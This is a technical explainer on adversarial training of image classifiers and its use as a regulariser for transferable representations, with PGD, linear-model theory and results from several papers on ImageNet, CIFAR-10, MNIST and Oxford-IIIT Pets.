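# Adversarial training as a regulariser for transferable representations

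## Two uses of adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, on inputs that have each been given a small change chosen to maximise the model's error. It began as a remedy for a weakness of image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify every image they tried by altering the image's pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Training a network on such images makes it harder to fool with new ones.

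Adversarial training also changes how the network handles unaltered images, sometimes for the better. Some researchers therefore use it as a regulariser, even when they are not concerned with attacks. A regulariser is a change to training that narrows the functions a model will learn, to improve its performance on unseen data. Both groups use much the same procedure, but they choose its settings differently and could easily disagree about whether a given run had worked.

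### Reusing a trained network

The Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset is used to train programs to name the breed of a cat or dog from a photograph. It covers 37 breeds, with 3,680 photographs for training and 3,669 for testing. That is about a hundred training photographs per breed, which is very few for a large network trained from scratch. People therefore usually start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. This reuse is called transfer learning, with ImageNet as the source task and pet breeds as the target task.

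The network's representation, also called an embedding, is most of what carries over. Nearly all of an image classifier's layers turn the pixels into this representation, which is a list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a common image network). The final layer then takes weighted sums of those numbers to give each class a score. That layer is useless for pets because its scores are for ImageNet's categories, but the representation may still separate a beagle from a basset hound.

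Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used Pets as one of twelve target tasks and reused their ImageNet networks in two ways:

- In fixed-feature transfer they froze the network's weights, swapped the final layer for a new one with random weights and 37 outputs, and trained only that layer, for 150 passes through the pet photographs.
- In full-network transfer they made the same swap and kept the same training settings, but let every weight in the network change.

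*Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a Microsoft blog post by the same team, notes that full-network transfer usually gives the more accurate classifier. Fixed-feature transfer tests the representation more directly. If the 2,048 numbers don't distinguish two breeds, a new final layer can't either, whereas full-network transfer can fix the problem by retraining the earlier layers.

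### Ordinary and adversarial objectives

Training needs a loss L, a number that is large when the network's prediction for an image x is far from the correct label y. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(x,y;\theta)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\theta)\,\Big]$$

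Here δ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the pixels; the label y stays the same. For each image, the inner step finds the δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max form standard, though the idea of minimising a worst-case loss goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald around 1940.

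The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. When ε = 0, δ must be zero and the second objective reduces to the first, so ordinary training is a special case of adversarial training.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size, and ε means little unless the norm is specified. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value move by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change, which can be spread thinly over the picture or concentrated in one small patch. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If those numbers are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1. An ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, changes each number by only about 2/255, so ε = 3 in ℓ2 can be a smaller disturbance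 than ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞.

### Finding the perturbation

No formula gives the worst δ for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and never leaves the budget. For one training image it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss.
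3. Take a step in that direction. For an ℓ∞ budget, move every value up or down by the same amount α, according to the sign of its gradient. For ℓ2, move along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α.
4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞, clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. For ℓ2, shrink the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the perturbed image in the ordinary way.

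In symbols, with Π for the projection, the ℓ∞ version is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y;\theta))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, taking seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient stays positive, the first five steps take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, but the projection cuts it back to 108, where it stays. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues took three steps of 2ε/3, just enough to cross the permitted range.

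PGD might stop at a poor local maximum, where the loss is far below the worst within the budget. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around single images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, and none found a much worse one. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find a much worse one either, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The weight update is also a concern, because it treats the perturbation as fixed even though the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this shift for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD is only approximate, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but in practice the adversarial loss still falls steadily.

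The method takes a lot of compute because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), an early effort to run PGD training on ImageNet, gives a rule of thumb that the training time is the ordinary time multiplied by the number of attack steps. The paper used 53 machines in parallel.

### What each side counts as success

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model first: what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The norm and ε limit what the attacker can change. ε should be small enough that the input's true class stays the same, because a classifier should change its answer when the true class changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that these limits are a poor match for real attacks, which needn't keep every pixel within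 a fixed distance. They defend them as a minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

The defender's score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public ranking on this basis in *RobustBench*, with four attacks in sequence and fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

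Some researchers who work on defences also object to fixing one ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report that robust accuracy at a single budget is still the main measure, and that it produces unstable rankings. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by five places or more. They propose measuring robustness across the whole range of budgets, which is still a measure of resistance to attack.

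For someone who wants a regulariser, ε is a setting to tune, like the learning rate. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the vectors that represent words inside a network. Because a perturbed vector corresponds to no actual word and an outsider has no access to that layer, they wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". They chose the ε that gave the best classification on held-out data. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) likewise got their results by tuning ε alone.

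Salman and colleagues applied the same logic to transfer. They trained ImageNet networks at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and, for each target task, searched for the budget that gave the best clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). They chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so that a lucky run wouldn't inflate the reported result. The smallest budgets would hardly interest a defender. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.01 spread evenly over a photograph changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0–255 scale, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store.

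It also doesn't matter to this user if the robustness later disappears. Full-network transfer minimises the ordinary loss on the pet photographs, which does nothing to preserve the network's initial resistance to attack. Salman and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of Shafahi and colleagues, who a year earlier had transferred robust networks so that they would stay robust on the new task.

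Two early networks show how much the measures can differ. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained one on ImageNet, using half clean images and half images perturbed in a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues trained the other on CIFAR-10, perturbing every image with PGD. Both were then tested against a many-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

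| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Adversarially trained network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 78.3% | 77.4% | 3.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so each row is best read separately. The ImageNet network kept nearly all its clean accuracy but was worthless as a defence. It reached about 74% accuracy under single-step attacks but failed against multi-step attacks of the same size. The CIFAR-10 network was among the most robust at the time, but the training that made it robust lowered its clean accuracy by eight points.

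Clean accuracy in this table is accuracy on the task each network trained on, so it is only a proxy for transfer performance, and possibly a misleading one. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50's clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% with ordinary training to 74.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and to 62.8% at a budget of 3. Earlier research had found that more accurate ImageNet networks tend to transfer better, so the 13-point loss could mean worse transfer, depending on how adversarial training changes the representation.

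### How the aims parted

Adversarial training has been used as a regulariser since it was first proposed. In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that training on them "might improve generalization". On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network had an error rate of 1.6% with weight decay, an ordinary regulariser, and below 1.2% with adversarial training. But they saw a gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and their method of finding perturbations was too slow for wide use.

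A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a method that needed less computation, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is in effect one PGD step of full size ε from the clean image. They trained on an even mix of the clean and the perturbed loss, and called the result "an effective regularizer". On MNIST it cut the test error of a network that already used dropout, another regulariser, from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on 10,000 digits. A larger network gave stronger evidence. It overfitted without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. Error on adversarial examples fell in the same experiments from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because accuracy and robustness improved together, the experiments couldn't show whether the robustness had caused the better accuracy.

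Miyato, Maeda and colleagues then made regularisation the purpose of adversarial training in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). Their paper opens with the problem of overfitting. Their variant perturbs each input to change the model's own prediction as much as possible, so it needs no labels. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) contrasts its method, which was designed for regularisation and also gave some robustness, with earlier methods designed for robustness, which gave some regularisation as a by-product.

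On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy, whereas it had increased it in the MNIST experiments. Their plausible explanation was that a regulariser helps when a model overfits, but ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their own training data, so a further constraint could hurt accuracy more than it helped. They recommended adversarial training when a model overfits or when security is a concern.

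The second use soon dominated. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every attack within a stated perturbation budget, and they judged their networks by how well they resisted attack. Their results also hint at how such training constrains a network. Small networks that could learn the task well with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image after PGD training. Larger networks could still learn the task, and PGD training became the standard defence. The robust ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues later reused for transfer were trained the same way.

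## What the perturbation penalises in a single task: theory

A linear regression model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. For this model, the worst perturbation has a simple formula, and substituting it into the adversarial training loss gives exactly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. For a deep network, the same reasoning gives only an approximation, which holds for small perturbations. Whether the penalty improves predictions on new data depends on the number of training examples and on whether the correct answer stays the same everywhere within the perturbation budget.

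### The exact penalty for a linear model

The prediction is ⟨x, θ⟩, the sum of the inputs x weighted by θ. The residual r = y − ⟨x, θ⟩ is the difference between the correct value y and the prediction, and the loss is r². Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, so the loss becomes (r − ⟨δ, θ⟩)², which depends on δ only through that change.

The dual norm of the weights measures this. It is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the weighted sum:

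$$\|\theta\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1}\langle u,\theta\rangle$$

A perturbation of size ε can therefore move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖\* in either direction. The worst one moves it further from y, on whichever side it already lies, so the two errors add:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(r-\langle\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) proves this for the ℓ2 norm, but the argument works for any norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation changes every input by the full ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight.

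Suppose the weights are 3 and 4, the residual is 1 and ε is 0.1. Without a perturbation the loss is 1.

- Under ℓ2, the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The worst perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the prediction by 0.5. The residual grows to 1.5 and the loss to 2.25.
- Under ℓ∞, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the prediction by 0.7. The residual grows to 1.7 and the loss to 2.89.

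If the weights were 5 and 0 instead, the loss would be 2.25 under both norms. An ℓ∞ budget therefore penalises weight more when it is spread over many inputs.

Multiplying out the square shows what kind of penalty this is:

$$r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\theta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$$

Under ℓ2, the last term is the ridge regression penalty, a standard regulariser that penalises the squared length of the weights. The less familiar middle term grows with the residual, so it penalises large weights more strongly on badly fitted examples and weakens as the model fits its training data.

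### Why random noise does much less

Adding random noise to the inputs is an older and cheaper regulariser, and it might seem to do the same job. But noise of length ε in a random direction is as likely to raise the prediction as to lower it, so the middle term averages out to zero. With d inputs, the average loss is

$$r^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2}{d}$$

In the example, this comes to 1.125, compared with 2.25 for the worst ℓ2 perturbation. The difference grows with the number of inputs because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the weights. For a photograph represented by 150,528 numbers, the noise would have to be 388 times as long to match even the last term of the adversarial penalty.

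Trained networks also respond to a few directions much more than to the rest. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, used a network's weights and the pattern of its active units to compute seven such directions for each MNIST digit. Moving the digits along these directions fooled the network 7.79% of the time, against 1.88% for random directions. A strong attack succeeded on 28.01% of digits. Removing the part of its perturbations that lay along the seven directions reduced the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the part along seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

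### The gradient penalty for networks

A deep network has no single set of weights between input and output, but for a small enough perturbation its loss is nearly linear in the input. The input gradient ∇ₓL, which records how fast the loss changes with each input value, then takes the place of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

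Under this approximation, adversarial training favours networks whose loss is flat around each training example. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues finds exactly the perturbation that maximises the right-hand side under an ℓ∞ constraint.

The linear example shows how the approximation breaks down. The ℓ2 norm of the input gradient is 10, so the formula gives a loss of 2 at ε = 0.1, when the true worst case is 2.25. At ε = 1, the formula gives 11, but the true worst case is 36. If the residual is zero, the gradient and the penalty are also zero, although a perturbation can still change the prediction and increase the loss.

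The error can also go the other way. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that the first-order estimate is valid only as ε approaches zero and isn't an upper bound on the loss. Chu trained a small network to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid, and says the estimate can be too low or too high. The network's units amplify small changes but level off for larger ones, so a steep gradient at the original input can exaggerate the effect of a large perturbation.

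Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network's output is exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. A larger perturbation switches some units on or off, and the network then follows a different linear function, which the gradient at the original image does not describe. PGD is less affected because it recomputes the gradient after every step. This difference may explain why the single-step training of Kurakin and colleagues gave so little protection against many-step attacks.

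### A penalty without gradients

If adversarial training with a small budget is close to a penalty on local sensitivity, we should be able to apply the penalty directly, without searching for perturbations. Researchers have tried penalising the input gradient, the curvature of the loss and the loss's departure from a straight line. All of these methods still differentiate the network with respect to its input, which Johnson and Rim found a way to avoid.

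Their method uses the fact that a ReLU layer's output equals its input minus the negative part it removes. During the normal forward pass, the method takes the removed part at each layer and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. For each ReLU layer, this gives a change in the class scores that reflects how strongly the later layers amplify the ReLU's effect. The method multiplies that change by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the network's actual scores, and penalises any loss of confidence in the class the network had predicted. A training epoch takes about as long as one with 2.8 PGD steps.

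They compared the result with PGD-trained networks on MNIST. Perturbation budgets are fractions of each image's ℓ2 norm, and the PGD networks were trained with a budget of 0.075. The first row of the table gives clean accuracy, and the other rows give accuracy under a strong standard set of attacks.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Gradient-free penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
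| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The gradient-free penalty matched three-step PGD up to a perturbation budget of 0.02 and 40-step PGD up to 0.012, then fell behind. Johnson and Rim attribute this to their directions describing the network only near the original image, a region that larger perturbations leave. The pattern fits the theory, but the match at small budgets is weak evidence. Even the ordinary network lost less than one percentage point at 0.02, so no defence could improve on it by much. The PGD networks had also been trained for a much larger budget than those at which the penalty matched them. Johnson and Rim say that results with such small margins need repeating with other random seeds.

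The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty helps on clean images, because the four clean accuracies differ by at most ten of the 10,000 test digits.

### Few examples or many

A penalty on large weights can improve or worsen predictions on clean inputs, and Javanmard and colleagues worked out when each happens in linear regression. They assumed Gaussian inputs, and labels equal to a true weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The number of weights p and the number of training examples n are both very large, with a fixed ratio n/p. In this setting they could calculate the ordinary risk (the expected squared error on new, unperturbed inputs) for any ℓ2 training budget.

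When there are fewer examples (n) than weights (p), many different weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. In this case, adversarial training with a small or moderate perturbation budget ε lowers the ordinary risk. The gain is largest when n/p is close to 1, where the risk of ordinary least squares grows without limit and even a tiny ε sharply reduces the risk.

With more examples than weights, the gain shrinks. Javanmard and colleagues give a formula for small ε, and if the noise and the true weights are equally strong it simplifies to

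$$\text{risk}\approx\frac{\rho}{\rho-1}-1.6\,\frac{\rho}{(\rho-1)^2}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \rho=\frac{n}{p}$$

The lowest possible risk on this scale is 1, which comes from noise that no model can predict. With two examples per weight, the risk is about 2 − 3.2ε for small ε, so a small budget helps a lot. With ten, it is about 1.11 − 0.20ε, so a very small budget helps only slightly. The harm also begins at a smaller ε than with two examples per weight, and the risk is already rising by about ε = 0.15.

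The reason is the usual trade-off between bias and variance. Shrinking the weights makes them depend less on the noise in the training set, but it also pulls them away from their true values. The noise is the bigger problem when there are few examples, but most of it averages out when there are many, leaving mainly the bias caused by shrinking.

More data can't remove that pull. With unlimited data, ordinary training returns the true weights, but adversarial training in this model returns them multiplied by a factor below one. This happens because adversarial training moves the input while holding the label fixed. In linear regression, moving the input changes the correct answer, so the model learns to respond too weakly to changes in the input.

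### When the correct answer doesn't change

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that training a model to ignore small changes to its input can hurt generalisation even when those changes don't alter the correct label. Image classification seems to meet this condition, since a tiny change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat.

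Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10. The network classified every training image correctly, both clean and perturbed, so it was large enough to be accurate and robust on the training set. Either the optimisation had settled on a poor solution among those that fit, or there were too few examples to pick out a good one. To rule out the first possibility, they built a problem with a convex loss, which has no poor local minima.

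In their problem, nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output equals the input. The few other inputs lie slightly to one side of a whole number, and their correct output is still that whole number. The true function is therefore a staircase, flat around each whole number, and a perturbation within the allowed set never changes the correct answer. The training labels also contain some noise.

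With 40 examples, the training inputs are mostly whole numbers, and ordinary training fits a nearly straight line, which is right for almost all common inputs. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around every training point, so it fits a staircase, which is badly wrong at the many whole numbers missing from so small a sample. With 25,000 examples, every whole number appears, and adversarial training does better than ordinary training because it also gets the rare inputs right.

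They then changed one setting so that the correct output was the same for every input. This made the robust function a flat line, which is also the simplest function. Adversarial training gave lower test error at every sample size because it made the fit less sensitive to noise in the labels.

In linear regression, adversarial training helps when examples are few and hurts when they are many. On the staircase the opposite happens, because the perturbation has a different effect there. In linear regression it favours smaller weights, which give a simpler model that is slightly wrong. On the staircase it requires a more complicated model that is right but takes more data to learn. So adversarial training is most likely to work as a regulariser when the robust function is both correct and simple.

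Adversarial training seems to help on some real datasets and hurt on others. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it lowered test error, most of all with few training examples. On CIFAR-10 it raised test error, but by less as they added training images. They extrapolate that enough images would close the gap, though it remained when they trained on the whole dataset.

Better coverage of the inputs can help even without new ground-truth labels. In the staircase problem, using an ordinary model to label 1,000 further inputs and then training adversarially on all of them removed most of the harm. Sampling perturbations at random hurt in much the same way as adversarial training when examples were few, probably because each whole number has only two perturbed neighbours and random sampling soon covers both.

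With too little data, adversarial training can even make a model less robust. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, with attacks that blurred the pictures or changed their lighting. Training with a larger perturbation budget increased the error under attack when there were only 20 or 50 training images, but adversarial training reduced it when there were more.

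### When the budget is as large as the signal

Enough data solves the staircase problem, but only because the perturbations are too small to change the correct answer. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the effect of more data when the perturbation budget approaches the difference between the classes.

They studied two classes whose features follow bell curves. Each feature averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, so μ is the strength of the signal. The model is linear, each weight has a maximum size, and the budget is an ℓ∞ one. They held ε fixed, increased the number of training examples, and followed the loss on clean test data. They describe three regimes:

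- With a weak adversary, where ε is well below μ, every additional example lowers the test loss. In their simulation this still held at half the signal strength.
- With a medium adversary, where ε is just below μ, the loss falls, then rises for a while, then falls again. The rising stretch becomes longer without limit as ε approaches μ.
- With a strong adversary, where ε is at least μ, the loss may fall at first, but beyond some point every additional example raises it.

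The worst-case loss penalises each unit of weight by ε, so using a feature lowers the loss only if the feature's average in the training data, after flipping the sign for the second class, is larger than ε in magnitude. In the strong regime, ε is above μ. The average in a small sample will still sometimes exceed ε by chance, usually with the correct sign, and the model then learns something useful. In a large sample the average is very close to μ, so the model ignores the feature.

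The medium regime is more doubtful. By the same rule, if ε is below μ, a larger sample makes the feature steadily more likely to pass with the correct sign, so the test loss should only fall. But Min and colleagues report a rise in both their theorem and a simulation, so the medium regime is best treated as unsettled.

They also proved that more data hurts under large perturbations in a second toy problem, where the loss is the number of misclassifications instead of a linear function. The warning about large budgets therefore doesn't depend on the medium regime. When ε is large enough to erase the difference between the classes, adversarial training teaches the model to ignore the features that separate them.

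### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

Much of the theory of regularisation is about the generalisation gap, which is how much better a model does on its training data than on new data. Chu derives an upper bound on this gap in terms of how much the loss can rise when the data move a given distance. The bound is a concave function of that distance, so each further step of the same size adds no more than the one before.

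Chu tested the idea by training networks on 1,000 MNIST images with single-step perturbations under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with ten runs at each budget ε. He plotted the gap between training and test accuracy against ε. Deeper and wider networks didn't have dramatically larger gaps, and many of the curves were concave, like the theoretical limit. But a concave curve can rise or fall, so we can't tell from the concavity whether a larger budget narrows the gap.

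Even a narrower gap doesn't guarantee better predictions. Test accuracy is training accuracy minus the gap, and adversarial training changes both of those terms. If a penalty cuts the gap from five points to two but lowers training accuracy from 99% to 93%, test accuracy falls from 94% to 91%. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues found giving the same answer for every image are an extreme case. With ten equally common classes, such a network is right about 10% of the time on both training and test images, so it has almost no gap but predicts no better than chance.

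The gap between training and test accuracy is a reliable guide only when training accuracy stays the same. It did for the two CIFAR-10 networks that Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, which both classified every clean training image correctly. The gap on clean images was 4.8 percentage points with ordinary training and 12.7 with adversarial training.

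## Why a representation might transfer better: theory

A network can lose accuracy on its source task and still learn a more useful representation, because only the representation carries over to the target task. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, gave the first rigorous account of how adversarial training could cause this. In their model, adversarial training discards weak evidence, which means whole source tasks under an ℓ2 budget and single input coordinates under an ℓ∞ budget. It helps only if the source data contain weak evidence worth discarding.

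### Many tasks that share a subspace

The model has T source tasks and one target task. Each task is to sort inputs into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. An input for task t is a list of p numbers:

$$x = y\,\mu_t + \eta, \qquad \mu_t = B a_t$$

Here η is random noise and μ_t is the task's signal, so inputs average μ_t in one class and −μ_t in the other. Tasks with longer signals are easier. All the signals lie in one subspace with r dimensions, where r is much smaller than p. All tasks share the matrix B, which describes this subspace, while the r numbers in a_t are specific to task t. For example, with p = 3 and r = 2, the signals would be arrows in a plane, while the noise would point in every direction.

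If we know the sheet, a new task is much easier to learn, because its examples have to determine only r numbers instead of p. The procedure for finding it goes like this:

1. For each source task, average y·x over the training examples. The result, μ̂_t, is an estimate of the signal. Then fit a linear classifier β_t of length at most 1, using the loss −y⟨β_t, x⟩. The best one points along the estimate and has length 1, so it equals μ̂_t/‖μ̂_t‖.
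2. Put the T classifiers side by side and use a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the r directions that together account for as much of them as possible. These directions are the representation.
3. Freeze the representation and fit r weights to the target task.

This is a linear version of fixed-feature transfer. Adversarial training changes only the fitting of the classifiers in step 1.

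The representation error is the sine of the angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. If the subspaces have several dimensions, there are several angles, and the squares of their sines add up. The target's excess risk is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any classifier in the model could reach. Up to constant factors, this excess risk is at most the representation error plus the error from fitting r weights to a limited number of target examples.

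### No gain without extra structure

Suppose first that all the signals have similar lengths and cover the subspace evenly. With n examples per source task, and n large enough, ordinary training satisfies the following bound with high probability:

$$\text{representation error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{r}{\sqrt{nT}}\left(\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{\log n}\right)$$

The sign ≲ hides a constant factor. The price of having many input coordinates, p, is spread over the examples of all the tasks together, nT. With m target examples, the excess risk is then at most of order

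$$\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}}$$

Training on the target task alone would give a bound of order √(p/m), which is far larger when p is large and source data are plentiful.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can bring the representation error below the order of √(rp/(nT)). When p is large, ordinary training already comes within a factor of √r of this limit, and they treat r as a small constant. So without further structure in the data, adversarial training can improve very little on ordinary training.

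### Under ℓ2, weak tasks drop out

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation costs ε times the dual norm of the weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the average worst-case loss on a source task is therefore

$$-\langle\beta,\hat\mu\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$$

For any length of β, the loss is lowest when β points in the direction of μ̂, and it then equals ‖β‖(ε − ‖μ̂‖). If the estimated signal μ̂ is longer than ε, the loss falls as β gets longer, so the best classifier has the maximum length of 1. If μ̂ is shorter than ε, any nonzero β raises the loss, so the best classifier is zero.

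Take two tasks whose estimated signals have lengths 1 and 5:

- ε = 0.5 keeps both tasks, and both classifiers are exactly what ordinary training would give.
- ε = 2 keeps only the strong task.
- ε = 6 removes both tasks and leaves no representation to learn.

If all the signals have the same length, the budget ε either changes nothing or removes them all, except when estimation error puts some tasks on the other side of ε from the rest.

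Removing a task can help because ordinary fitting scales every classifier to length 1, however unreliable its direction. Suppose there are 100 input coordinates with noise of variance 1, and 2,500 examples per task. The noise in each estimated signal then has a length of about √(100/2,500) = 0.2. This tilts a signal of length 5 by about 2 degrees and a signal of length 1 by about 11 degrees, yet the SVD gives the two classifiers equal weight. Adversarial training with ε = 2 removes the badly tilted classifiers. It also leaves fewer classifiers to average over, which is a disadvantage. If the strong tasks had signals of length 1.2 instead of 5, dropping the weak ones would probably do more harm than good.

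The theorem assumes a wide separation. Some tasks have signals of ordinary length, while a fixed share of the tasks have signals at least of order α_T, a quantity that grows without limit as the number of tasks increases. The budget must fall between the two groups:

$$\max_{\text{weak}}\|a_t\|+c\sqrt{\frac{p\log T}{n}}\;\le\;\varepsilon\;\le\;\min_{\text{strong}}\|a_t\|-c\sqrt{\frac{p\log T}{n}}$$

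The square root is a safety margin for error in the estimated lengths, and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With 100 tasks and c = 1, the example above would allow any ε from about 1.4 to 4.6. Within the permitted range, the bound on the representation error shrinks by a factor of α_T:

$$\text{representation error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{r}{\alpha_T\sqrt{nT}}\left(\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{\log n}\right)$$

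The excess risk on a target task with a signal of length α is at most of order

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{m}}+\frac{1}{\alpha_T}\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}}$$

Only the second term differs from ordinary training. If strong signals are ten times as long as weak ones, the part of the bound due to the representation falls to about a tenth, while the part due to having few target examples does not change.

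In the single-task theory of Min and colleagues, more data did harm when the budget was as large as the signal. Here the theorem requires a budget that large for the weak tasks. This makes the source classifiers for those tasks useless, which improves the representation.

The theorem also requires the strong tasks alone to cover all r directions of the subspace. If a direction appears only in weak tasks, a budget of 2 deletes it from the representation, and fitting a new final layer can't recover it for a target task that depends on it.

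I would also expect much of this gain to be available without any adversary.

One could apply the SVD to the estimated signals μ̂_t instead of the unit-length classifiers. Strong tasks would then automatically count for more, because their signals are longer. If the strong signals are all of similar length, the argument in Deng and colleagues' proof gives the same improvement by a factor of α_T. In this model, adversarial training compensates for a weakness of the ordinary procedure, which discards information about how strong each task is.

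### Under ℓ∞, weak coordinates drop out

An ℓ∞ budget instead adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The best classifier now comes from shrinking each coordinate of the estimated signal towards zero by ε, setting it to zero if it would cross, and rescaling the result to length 1:

$$\hat\mu_j\;\to\;\mathrm{sign}(\hat\mu_j)\,\max(|\hat\mu_j|-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

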